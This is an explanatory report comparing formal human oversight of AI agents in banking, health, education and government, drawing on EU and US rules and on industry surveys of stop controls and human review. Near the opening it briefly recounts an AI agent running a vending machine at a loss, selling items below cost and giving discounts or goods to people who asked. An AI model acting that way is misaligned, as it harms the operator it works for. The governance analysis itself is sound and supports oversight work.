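# Why formal human oversight of AI agents differs between banking, health, education and government

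## What formal human oversight is, and three explanations of why it varies

Human oversight of AI means giving people the job of checking what an AI system does and the power to change or stop it. Banks, hospitals, schools and government offices use AI systems to make decisions or prepare them for staff, but not all of them put the job of oversight in writing. People often claim that banks do so more often than public bodies. This claim is hard to test without definitions, because people use "oversight" for anything from signing off each decision to reading a quarterly report.

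### Agents, deployers and overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, using tools or other software, with limited human direction. An example is a system that reads a mortgage application, looks up the applicant's income, decides whether to approve it and sends the letter. A chatbot that answers a question about mortgage rates is not an agent in this sense.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis, opens with an office vending machine. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run the machine, including choosing stock, setting prices and managing inventory. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, and the agent had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters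 it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Much of the trouble came from a series of small decisions. Agents are harder to oversee than a system that produces one score at a time, partly because a person who looks at a single step may find nothing wrong with it.

The deployer of an AI system is the organisation that uses it in its work, and the provider is the one that built it. The EU definition of a deployer, as reproduced by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, covers both companies and public authorities. So a bank and a welfare office that buy the same agent are both deployers, and they face the same choice about who should watch it.

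Formal human oversight is a written duty, given to identified people, to approve, monitor or review an AI system's decisions, with power to change or stop them. A policy that "staff will keep an eye on the system" does not qualify, because it does not identify who is responsible. Appointing an officer who can only write memos does not qualify either, because the officer has no power to change or stop a decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight does not arise incidentally, and that somebody has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Their framework is the work of twenty researchers from fields including psychology, law and computer science.

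Oversight is effective when it catches and corrects errors in practice, regardless of the written duty. Gaube and colleagues measure it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The person may take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or rely on it selectively enough that the two together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

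An organisation can have formal oversight without effective oversight, or the reverse. A caseworker who habitually double-checks odd refusals without being asked provides some effective oversight but no formal oversight. Formal oversight that isn't effective is probably the more common worry. An article on preparing for the EU's AI rules from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

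### One request for money, handled in different ways

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €3,000 loan, or to a welfare office for a €3,000 benefit. In both cases, an AI agent reads her application, fetches her income records from another database, applies the rules and decides to refuse.

Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", an agent's refusal of an application takes effect only after a loan officer or caseworker agrees to it. If the agent has misread the applicant's income, the reviewer has a chance to notice before the applicant hears anything. But every applicant has to wait, including those whose applications the agent handled correctly.

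Under live monitoring, or "human on the loop", the agent sends the refusal by itself while a person watches the decisions go out and can intervene. That person will probably not notice her case, but might notice that refusals have doubled since noon.

With later review, the refusal takes effect and somebody checks it afterwards, because it was in a sample, an auditor pulled the file or she appealed. If she is wrongly refused a loan, she can try another bank, but there is usually no second welfare office to try if she is wrongly refused a benefit, and she may be behind on her rent before anyone hears the appeal. If she is wrongly approved for a loan and cannot repay it, the bank loses its own money, whereas a welfare office that overpays her may be able to demand the money back. A delay in finding a mistake can therefore harm her much more than it harms the organisation.

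All of these arrangements also need a stop control, a tested way to halt the system (called a "kill switch" in surveys). If a software update makes the agent misread everyone's income, staff cannot correct the refusals one by one as fast as the agent issues them.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) ties the choice of oversight to risk, with a person in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses and on the loop for low-risk ones. That is a reasonable starting point, though it wrongly implies that prior approval is the strongest form of oversight for every purpose. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. Someone reviewing a month of decisions can see that the agent refuses one group of applicants more often than another,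 which an officer approving one file at a time cannot.

The forms also differ greatly in cost. Take an agent that makes 2,000 decisions a day and a reviewer who needs 3 minutes for each (both figures are only illustrative). The daily work is then:

- **Prior approval of everything:** 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. That is about 13 reviewers working 7.5 hours each, before holidays and sickness.
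- **Later review of a 5% sample:** 100 × 3 = 300 minutes, or 5 hours, which is less than one person's day.
- **Live monitoring:** 7.5 hours for one person watching through one working day. If all 2,000 decisions fall within that day, one goes past every 13.5 seconds, so the watcher can read totals and alerts but not files. If the system flags one decision in ten for a proper look, those 200 decisions add another 10 hours.

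Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and 1% of them, or 20, are wrong. A random 5% sample will contain one wrong decision on average, and has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. Over five working days that chance rises above 99%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a recurring fault, but it does little for the people the agent has wronged, since about 19 of each day's 20 wrong decisions are not in the sample. With prior approval, a person sees all 20, but this helps only if the person recognises the errors, and Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which overseers did not.

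Understaffing can also make a written duty meaningless. If an office promises to approve every decision but employs six reviewers instead of 13, they have 81 seconds for each file. Its formal oversight is still identical to that of the fully staffed office.

### The explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that sectors face different regulatory pressure, which requires binding rules or supervisory expectations and an outside body that can inspect and punish. If this is the main cause, written oversight should appear soon after a rule is introduced and be less common where the rule doesn't apply, even within a single bank. A public body under equally strict rules and inspection should have oversight much like a bank's. Finding that banks give the same oversight to systems that no rule covers would count against this explanation.

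Institutional capacity means the staff, skills, records, systems and money that an organisation has for overseeing AI. The arithmetic above shows why it might matter more than any rule. If it does, we would expect a large hospital group to have better oversight than a small lender, and two organisations under the same rule to differ according to their staffing. We would also expect a new rule for an understaffed body to produce documents but few corrected decisions. Regulators need capacity too. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. A regulator without that expertise cannot put much pressure on the organisations it oversees.

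Another explanation is liability, the legal and financial consequences that fall on an organisation or a person when a decision causes harm. If liability drives oversight, organisations would put their overseers where mistakes cost them money. The bank would watch its approvals more closely than its refusals, because it bears the loss on a bad loan. The welfare office that can reclaim overpayments would do little until a court made it pay for its errors, and would then act even if no rule had changed. An organisation may also name an overseer mainly to have someone to blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić point to research on the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients become scapegoats for failures that began in an opaque AI system. Liability would then increase formal oversight but do little to make oversight effective.

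These causes are hard to separate. A fine is both regulation and liability, and a bank may hire specialists because its supervisor expects it to. The most useful cases are therefore those where one cause changes and the others don't, such as when a rule lapses but the staff remain, or when an office gets a strict duty but has nobody to carry it out.

Sectors may simply give AI different tasks, in which case none of the three explanations is needed. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of guidance on the EU's AI Act, treats a system that decides who is eligible for a benefit as high-risk. Its examples outside that category include a system that suggests suitable support services and pre-fills the application, and one that only recommends which office should assess a claim. A welfare office that uses AI only in these ways has no AI decisions on benefits to approve, so a "no"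 in a survey on oversight would not be a failing. If different tasks explain the gap between sectors, it should disappear among organisations that use AI for the same task.

Or sectors may oversee AI agents in similar ways but report it differently. Banks have an established practice called model risk management, in which they list, test, independently challenge and monitor the models they rely on. They therefore have a name for the activity and staff who can answer a questionnaire about it. They also have a reason to give the answer their supervisor would like to hear. In a welfare office, a caseworker may sign every decision under ordinary administrative procedure without anyone calling it AI oversight. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink once someone inspects the records instead of relying on questionnaires.

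### What European law requires, and from when

European law offers an early test of regulatory pressure, because its general rules cover lending, education and public benefits together.

The oldest of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the third exception, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not explicitly require human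 intervention to be one of them. A bank will usually rely on contract or consent and a welfare office on a statute, so the bank's duty to provide human intervention is somewhat more clearly worded.

This difference is modest, and Article 22 is a weak basis for formal oversight. An organisation using the contract or consent exception can comply by having a person review a decision only when someone complains. The article also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to place a person somewhere in the process, since a decision that a person really makes falls outside it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed one way around the rule in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

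The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 14* requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which comes close to formal human oversight as defined above.

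Neither article requires prior approval of a loan or a benefit. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, is the only use for which the Act requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and even there it allows exceptions. For other uses, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and deployers have some freedom in how they organise it. A bank and a welfare office could therefore both comply with very different arrangements.

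The high-risk list does not obviously favour one sector. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* lists eight areas, including education and essential private and public services. In the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the essential services area covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, including healthcare services. AI in medical devices can also be classed as high-risk through product safety law. Agents have no special status here. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, so their classification depends on how the deployer uses them.

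Article 26 does treat the sectors differently in two ways. A financial institution meets the duty to monitor a system's operation by following the governance rules already in financial services law, but it must still assign overseers. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems and must not use one that is missing from the EU database.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the listed areas were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Lawmakers attributed the changes to late technical standards and late national authorities, and did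 not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The duties will not apply to a system already in use when they begin unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but an unchanged credit-scoring system at a private bank has no final deadline.

The same law softened a duty already in force. Since February 2025, organisations using AI have had to address their staff's "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

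So the Act's high-risk duties cannot explain the current gap between banks and public bodies. Some organisations will have prepared for the original date, which had been public since 2024, and may have put some oversight in writing as a result. But credit scoring and benefit decisions shared that date, so if banks prepared sooner, they did so for another reason. Possible reasons are the rules specific to each sector, the staff each already had and the losses each risked.

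## What surveys show about the gap between banks and public bodies

Banks do better than government on most measures in the surveys quoted in this debate, but it is much less clear whether they also do better on formal human oversight. The companies that ran the surveys asked about other things, such as AI governance in general, technical controls and what worries managers most. To test whether banks oversee AI agents more formally, a researcher would ask both banks and public bodies who has a written duty to approve, monitor or review what an agent does in similar decisions.

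### AI governance in general

The largest survey was conducted by IDC, a market research firm, for SAS, which sells data and AI software. It covered 2,375 IT and business leaders worldwide, according to SAS's *Study*, a press release on the banking results. IDC scored their organisations on a "Trustworthy AI Index", which measures how extensively an organisation has adopted practices, technologies and governance frameworks meant to make its AI ethical, transparent and reliable. The government edition of SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2026) reports that 23.4% of banks reach the highest level of the index, compared with 20.1% of insurers, 20% of life sciences companies and 15.3% of government bodies.

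That puts banks 8 percentage points ahead of government. SAS does not say how many government bodies it surveyed, but its regional percentages are consistent with a total of about 260. If the banking sample was about as large, the gap is probably not due to chance alone.

The gap varies a lot by region:

| Region | Banks at the top level | Government bodies at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 32% | 5% |
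| Middle East, Turkey and Africa | 30% | 10% |
| Asia Pacific | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Latin America | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| World | 23.4% | 15.3% |

In Europe, about 16% of government bodies are at a high level, also a lower share than among banks there. Latin America is the exception, with government 10 points ahead of banks. But the regional groups are small, so the Latin American and North American results are weak evidence. The Latin American percentages are consistent with a group of 30 government bodies, in which 10 points would be three bodies. The North American percentages are consistent with a group of 40, in which 5% would be two agencies.

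A high score on this index does not show that anyone is assigned to check decisions. An agency could document its models and data very well and still let an agent refuse benefits without assigning anyone to review the refusals. IDC also compared each organisation's score with how much its leaders said they trusted AI. SAS reports high trust combined with weak practices in 34% of banks and 38% of government bodies, a gap of only 4 points. This measure is arguably closer to effective oversight, because people who trust a system too much are less likely to catch its errors.

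The survey also gives some reason to doubt that a lack of specialists alone explains why government is behind. According to the SAS press release, 42% of banks report a shortage of specialised AI skills, while 29.9% of government bodies name a lack of specialised technical staff as a challenge. But a bank that attempts more with AI will probably notice a shortage sooner, so government may still lack the people it needs.

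A smaller survey also found a gap between financial services and government. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling how sensitive data moves, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in the second quarter of 2026. Its report, *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), scores each organisation out of 100 based on how many of 19 AI governance capabilities it had. Financial services and healthcare both averaged 36, education 27 and the federal government 25.

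The 11-point gap between finance and the federal government equals about two of the 19 capabilities on the list. One of the 19 is human review, and another is having written responsibilities for AI data governance. Most of the others are technical or contractual, such as keeping complete logs, isolating AI from the network and enforcing rules on vendors. A bank could therefore be two capabilities ahead of an agency without having any more human oversight. The healthcare score also shows that the gap isn't simply between banks and everyone else.

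Kiteworks found a larger gap in general data security, where finance scores 43 and the federal government 23. It attributes the finance score to model risk management and to DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. This explanation is plausible, but the survey does not test it, and Kiteworks' regional results complicate it. European organisations face the strictest AI rules in the sample, yet they appear in the best-performing group slightly less often than expected from their share of the sample.

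### Limits and stop controls for agents

The figures people most often cite against government come from an earlier survey, reported in Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025), a forecast for 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, the research firm Centiment surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in ten industries, almost all from organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

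Respondents reported whether their organisation had particular controls over AI. One was "purpose binding", which means enforcing limits on what an agent is authorised to do. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of an AI tutor that, without such limits, might read disciplinary records or health information on the school's network. In the table below, the first three figures for education come from that article and the rest come from the forecast. A dash marks a missing figure.

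| | Finance | Health | Education | Government | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforced limits on an agent's purpose | – | 68% | 79% | 90% | 63% |
| No stop control | – | 59% | 68% | 76% | 60% |
| No way to isolate AI from the network | – | 55% | 74% | 81% | 55% |
| No central gateway for AI's access to data | 60% | 77% | – | 90% | 57% |
| No dedicated controls on AI's access to data | 5% | 14% | – | 33% | 7% |
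| Board not engaged on AI governance | 40% | 55% | – | 71% | 54% |
| No decision-making agents in use or planned | 73% | 86% | – | 90% | 76% |

The first three rows have no figure for finance, so the well-known 90% and 76% show that government is behind the average organisation, but not how far it is behind banks. In the next three rows, which include finance, government is about 30 points behind. Healthcare is close to the average for stop controls and network isolation, and slightly below it for purpose limits.

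Education also trails global benchmarks, by double digits on purpose limits and network isolation but by only 8 points on stop controls. The education edition of Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* describes the gap as double digits across critical controls, which is not true of stop controls.

The last row of the table suggests a much less worrying reason for government's poor results. Nine in ten government bodies had no plans for agents that make decisions, and 95% had none for agents that connect to other software through programming interfaces. An office without agents has nothing to limit or switch off. Kiteworks nevertheless writes that government organisations are deploying agents they cannot constrain or terminate, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures.

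Kiteworks also reports results for organisations of any kind that are just starting with AI. Of these, 81% lack purpose limits, 79% lack a stop control and 72% cannot isolate AI from the network. The figures for government are 90%, 76% and 81%. Government bodies therefore look much like other beginners, and much of their apparent deficit may come from how little they have done with AI so far. The forecast doesn't compare banks and agencies that have used agents for equally long, which would help to settle this.

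The survey may also have included few government bodies. Kiteworks does not publish sector sample sizes, but 21 is the smallest group that fits every percentage it gives for government. The finance percentages fit a group as small as 40. If only 21 government bodies responded, each one changes the result by almost 5 percentage points.

If the group did have 21 members, the 76% without a stop control would be 16 of them. If it was also a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for all such bodies would run from about 55% to 89%, which includes the 60% found for all respondents. The interval for bodies without purpose limits would run from about 71% to 97%, which excludes the overall figure of 63%. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that government bodies are less likely to have purpose limits, but weak evidence that they are less likely to have stop controls.

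### Whether 72% of banks lack a stop control

The figure most often quoted against banks is a misreading. It appears in the headline of a 2026 article in the trade newspaper American Banker, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. Next to the 76% for government, it would suggest almost no gap in stop controls.

The number comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals in April 2026. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and services to banks, asked them in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. They had four options:

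- **Reporting AI failures to regulators:** 37.83%
- **Protocols for stopping a model:** 34.35%
- **Customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks:** the remaining 28% or so, split between these two options.

The 72% is the sum of the first two answers. Respondents chose their bank's weakest area and did not report whether it had a stop control. A banker whose bank had an excellent stop control would still have to choose it if every other area were even better. Another banker's bank might have no stop control, but the banker might choose failure reporting because it was in a worse state. The share of banks without a stop control could therefore be well below 34% or well above 72%. The respondents are also individual bankers, so several may work at one bank.

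American Banker gives the two percentages separately in its text. But it also writes that more than a third of bankers cannot say with confidence that they have kill switches, which doesn't follow from the question either. The survey shows that many bankers consider their ability to stop a model a relative weakness. It doesn't show whether banks are better or worse at this than government.

Wolters Kluwer also asked bankers for the main driver of "safe AI" at their bank. Of 230 respondents, 36.52% chose risk mitigation and 30% chose regulatory compliance. Wolters Kluwer concludes that the sector is governing AI "from the inside out", but the difference is about 15 people, which could easily be chance. The options also overlap, because a bank may reduce a risk to avoid punishment by its supervisor. Still, the answers suggest that many bankers don't see regulation as the only reason banks oversee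 AI.

### Human review has no breakdown by sector

Of the controls in these surveys, human review is the closest to formal human oversight. In the late 2025 forecast, Kiteworks found that 59% of organisations had a human in the loop, more than had a stop control or purpose limits. It did not publish that figure separately for banks, hospitals, schools or government bodies.

The survey's published figures allow a rough estimate of the gap in human review between finance and government. Organisations whose boards paid attention to AI governance were 24 points more likely to have a human in the loop than the rest. Since 54% of boards were not engaged and 59% of all organisations had a human in the loop, the rates would be about 72% with an engaged board and 48% without one. Applying these rates to each sector's share of engaged boards gives about 62% for finance and 55% for government, a gap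 of 7 points. This assumes that the sectors differ only in board attention, which is surely wrong. Banks might have more reviewers for other reasons, and agencies might have more because administrative law requires an official to sign. Still, the estimate shows that a 30-point gap in board attention need not mean a similar gap in human review.

By the second quarter of 2026, the share of organisations with human review had apparently fallen to 30%. Kiteworks describes the later survey as a test of the earlier forecast and concludes that gaps in containing AI had widened. But it seems unlikely that half of all organisations with human reviewers dropped them in about six months. The later figure is for review of "high-risk AI actions", which Kiteworks describes in its list of capabilities as review before an AI system accesses high-risk data. Giving permission to read a file is different from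 approving a loan. The mix of respondents may also have changed, and technology companies made up 36% of the later sample.

A different sample and different wording may therefore have moved the result by 29 points, which is about as large as the gap between finance and government on any measure in the forecast. If security staff in one sector understood "human in the loop" a little differently from those in another, that alone could produce a sizeable gap.

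When Wolters Kluwer asked bankers which human factor posed the greatest risk to AI safety at their bank, the most common answer was automation bias, at 34.21%, ahead of a shortage of skills and staff using unauthorised tools. Respondents could again choose only one answer, and the results don't measure how often reviewers miss errors. But they suggest bankers know that a reviewer may fail to disagree with the machine when necessary.

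### Why the figures cannot be combined

These surveys differ too much in what they measure and whom they cover to be averaged into one estimate of the gap.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, main report September 2025 | 2,375 IT and business leaders; about 260 in government, inferred from percentages | How far has the organisation adopted trustworthy AI practices? | A separate result for human oversight |
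| Kiteworks, late 2025 | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders; perhaps 21 in government and 40 in finance | Which controls are in place? | Human review by sector; stop controls in finance |
| Kiteworks, second quarter of 2026 | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals; about 73 in finance, 37 in health, 18 in education and 18 in federal government | Which security and AI governance controls are in place? | Individual AI controls by sector |
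| Wolters Kluwer, April 2026 | 230 US bankers | Which area is weakest or riskiest? | Any public body; whether a control exists |

Stop controls, monitoring and prior approval also deal with different failures. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated a dormant program and lost $440 million in 45 minutes, according to American Banker. A quick way to stop the program would have saved most of that money, while trades were happening too fast for people to approve each one. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, contrasts this with a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. In that case the failure is in monitoring, because nobody knows there is a reason to stop the model. An organisation could be well protected against one of these failures and have no protection against the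 other, so we would learn little by averaging its controls.

"Stop control" has more than one meaning. Kiteworks gives two figures for the share of organisations that have one, 30% and 21%. According to a note, the 30% refers to a formal, documented capability, which is distinct from terminating sessions automatically. Among organisations with AI in production, 23% had never tested their stop control. Some documented stop controls may therefore fail when needed.

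Model risk management already makes it easier for banks to answer questionnaires, and the choice of respondents could add to that advantage. Kiteworks mostly surveyed people in IT, security and compliance. A head of IT security in a welfare ministry will probably know whether an agent has an off switch, but may not know that a caseworker signs every refusal.

Respondents were sometimes unsure about their own systems. In the 2026 survey, 49% could not identify their organisation's log management platform without consulting a colleague. More organisations claimed to send AI access logs to a central system (33%) than to generate such logs (29%), which is impossible. Kiteworks acknowledges this inconsistency and attributes it to the framing of the questions.

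The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Kiteworks recommends that organisations unify their data exchange and put AI behind a central gateway, which is close to what it sells. SAS sells AI software to both banks and governments, and Wolters Kluwer benefits when bankers worry about compliance. All three published results that are unflattering to their customers, but such results also help sales. A sponsor also has more reason to ask what an organisation lacks than whether its existing procedures are adequate. None of this is reason to assume that the sponsors invented their findings. Kiteworks also acknowledges using AI to analyse the data for its forecast and to help write the text.

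### How large the gap is, and in which direction

Surveys from two sponsors, using different samples and measures, both found finance ahead of government, so the direction of the gap is fairly well established for AI governance in general. Its size is uncertain. Government is 8 points behind banks in the share reaching the top of IDC's index, and 11 points behind finance on Kiteworks' AI governance score. The gaps of about 30 points come from the smallest sample, so I expect a larger survey to find smaller ones.

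I would not extend the claim to public bodies as a whole, because healthcare, which includes public and private organisations, matches finance on the later Kiteworks score. Education looks more like government, but its score is based on only about 18 respondents.

The surveys do not establish a gap between banks and public bodies in formal human oversight of AI agents. It seems more likely than not that banks put oversight duties in writing more often, because they are ahead on related measures such as board attention and dedicated AI controls. But government's smaller use of agents and unreported checks by its officials could explain much of the difference.

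Better evidence would have to start from individual AI systems and the records of who approved, changed or stopped their decisions. Some sources partly meet this need, such as US federal agencies' published inventories of their AI uses and a Cambridge survey of financial firms, but each covers only one side of the comparison. Until someone asks banks and public bodies the same question, specific cases are a better guide to why oversight differs than survey percentages.

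## American bank supervision and its 2026 exclusion of AI agents

American banks have managed the risks of their models under written supervisory guidance since 2011. In April 2026 federal supervisors replaced that guidance with a version that leaves out AI agents. If banks oversee AI mainly because supervisors tell them how, we would expect them to oversee agents less carefully than their older models.

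Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. The states also supervise the banks they charter.

### How a bank checks a credit model

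Suppose a bank builds a statistical model that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default. The bank automatically lends to applicants whose risk is below, say, 5% and refuses the rest. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the three agencies issued jointly, describes sound practice for such a model.

The bank records the model in an inventory of models it is developing or using. It also judges how material the model is, based on its purpose and how much business it affects. A model used to decide a quarter of the bank's lending deserves much more scrutiny than one used to predict how many customers will visit a branch.

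The developers then test the model on applicants whose records they did not use to build it, and on applicants from a different period. Validators then check, usually before the bank first uses the model, whether its design, assumptions and data make sense, and compare its estimates with what actually happened. They might object that the developers used only the records of past borrowers, so the model has learned little about the people the bank used to refuse. A bank that urgently needs the model before validation is complete can limit its use or monitor it more closely.

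Validation is part of what the agencies call "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need enough knowledge to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to have it fixed. A junior analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model on time would probably lack the independence and the standing.

The bank monitors the model's results once it is in use. Suppose the model predicts an average default rate of 3% for 10,000 approved loans, or about 300 defaults, but 420 borrowers default. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so 420 would be about seven standard deviations above the prediction. Bad luck with individual borrowers could not plausibly explain that, but a recession could, because it affects many borrowers at once. The bank would then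 consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

This comparison only works for people who got a loan. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can miss a model that wrongly refuses thousands of them. As the liability explanation predicts, the bank knows much more about the errors that cost it money than about wrongful refusals.

Examiners from the supervising agency inspect all this. They can ask for the inventory and validation reports and question the staff responsible. They can also issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address.

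None of these steps requires a person to decide on an individual loan. People approve the model for use, challenge it and respond to its results, but an applicant with an estimated risk of 5.1% may receive a refusal that nobody at the bank has read. A bank can send borderline cases to a loan officer, but the guidance does not call for this. Under the guidance, sound governance includes naming the people responsible for each stage, from development to monitoring. A bank that follows it therefore has formal human oversight of its credit model through later review, without anyone having to approve each loan in advance.

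### The guidance of April 2026

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the original model risk guidance in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with new guidance, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models. The general guidance still covers credit models.

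The agencies state in a footnote that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and most current agents run on it. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as machine-learning models that produce credit scores.

The agencies' explanation is very short, but the old method also suits agents poorly for a practical reason. A credit model gives the same score each time for the same inputs, so validators can compare thousands of scores with later defaults. An agent might read the same payslip differently on two occasions and take several actions before it reaches a decision. The company that supplies the underlying model may also change it after validation. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary of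 later OCC work, reports that the OCC recognises that checking such a system at one point in time may not be enough.

The exclusion can leave part of a single loan decision outside the guidance. If a bank's AI agent selects and interprets an applicant's records, then passes them to a conventional credit model, the guidance does not cover the agent, though it presumably still covers the model. Even if the bank validated the model well, that would do little to help an applicant whose income the agent had entered wrongly.

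The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a threshold that the great majority of American banks fall below. It may still apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. According to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025), the OCC had already announced in October 2025 that it would not give a community bank negative feedback solely because of how often or how broadly the bank validated its models.

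The guidance has little legal force even for the largest banks. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they reserve the right to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The exclusion therefore weakened oversight of agents less than it may seem, because even if the guidance had covered agents, a bank could have ignored it for them without breaking any rule.

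### The promised request for information

When they issued the guidance, the agencies also planned to publish a request for information "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The OCC has said only that the request will cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative AI and agents. Such a request collects comments and creates no duties.

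The agencies' earlier request for information on AI suggests that guidance may be slow to follow. In March 2021 they asked banks how they used AI, how they controlled it and whether they needed clearer rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). Five years later the agencies excluded the newest forms of AI from their guidance and planned another request for information.

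FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a narrower request that the FDIC published in late November 2026 about its own information technology examinations. The FDIC mentions agentic AI as one source of new threats and asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from a controlled experiment. This is not the joint request that the agencies promised in April.

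### Duties that still apply to an agent

A bank remains responsible for what its AI agents do. In the footnote that excludes agents, the agencies also write that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls on any tool the guidance does not cover. If a bank let an agent approve bad loans for months without checking them, its supervisor could treat that as an unsafe or unsound practice. But the supervisor would have to argue from general principles, because it could not cite a specific standard for agents.

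Applicants have more specific protection under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low or that the application did not meet its internal standards. These duties apply whether a loan officer, a credit model or an agent made the decision.

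A bank can usually calculate which inputs to a conventional credit model lowered an applicant's score most. An agent that runs on a language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with why it refused the application. Suppose it mistakes an applicant's monthly income for her annual income. If the refusal letter cites low income, she has a chance to notice the mistake, but if it cites her short credit history, she may spend a year trying to fix the wrong problem.

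The duty to give reasons therefore encourages a bank to record what its agent did, or to leave the final decision to a model it can explain. It doesn't require anyone to approve or reconsider a refusal. The damages are also small for a bank with $30 billion in assets. An applicant who sues successfully can recover her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Punitive damages in a class action cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. Legal fees, enforcement by regulators and bad publicity may cost the bank more.

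Banks also have to oversee the companies that supply their agents. The agencies issued guidance on this in 2023 and proposed a replacement in September 2026. Neither version sets enforceable standards, and under both, a bank that buys an agent keeps its own legal obligations to customers.

### What examiners ask about agents

Examiners asked banks about AI even while they had no guidance on agents. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, relies on unnamed people familiar with the examinations. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and to describe their human oversight and stop controls. One said AI came up in every bank examination.

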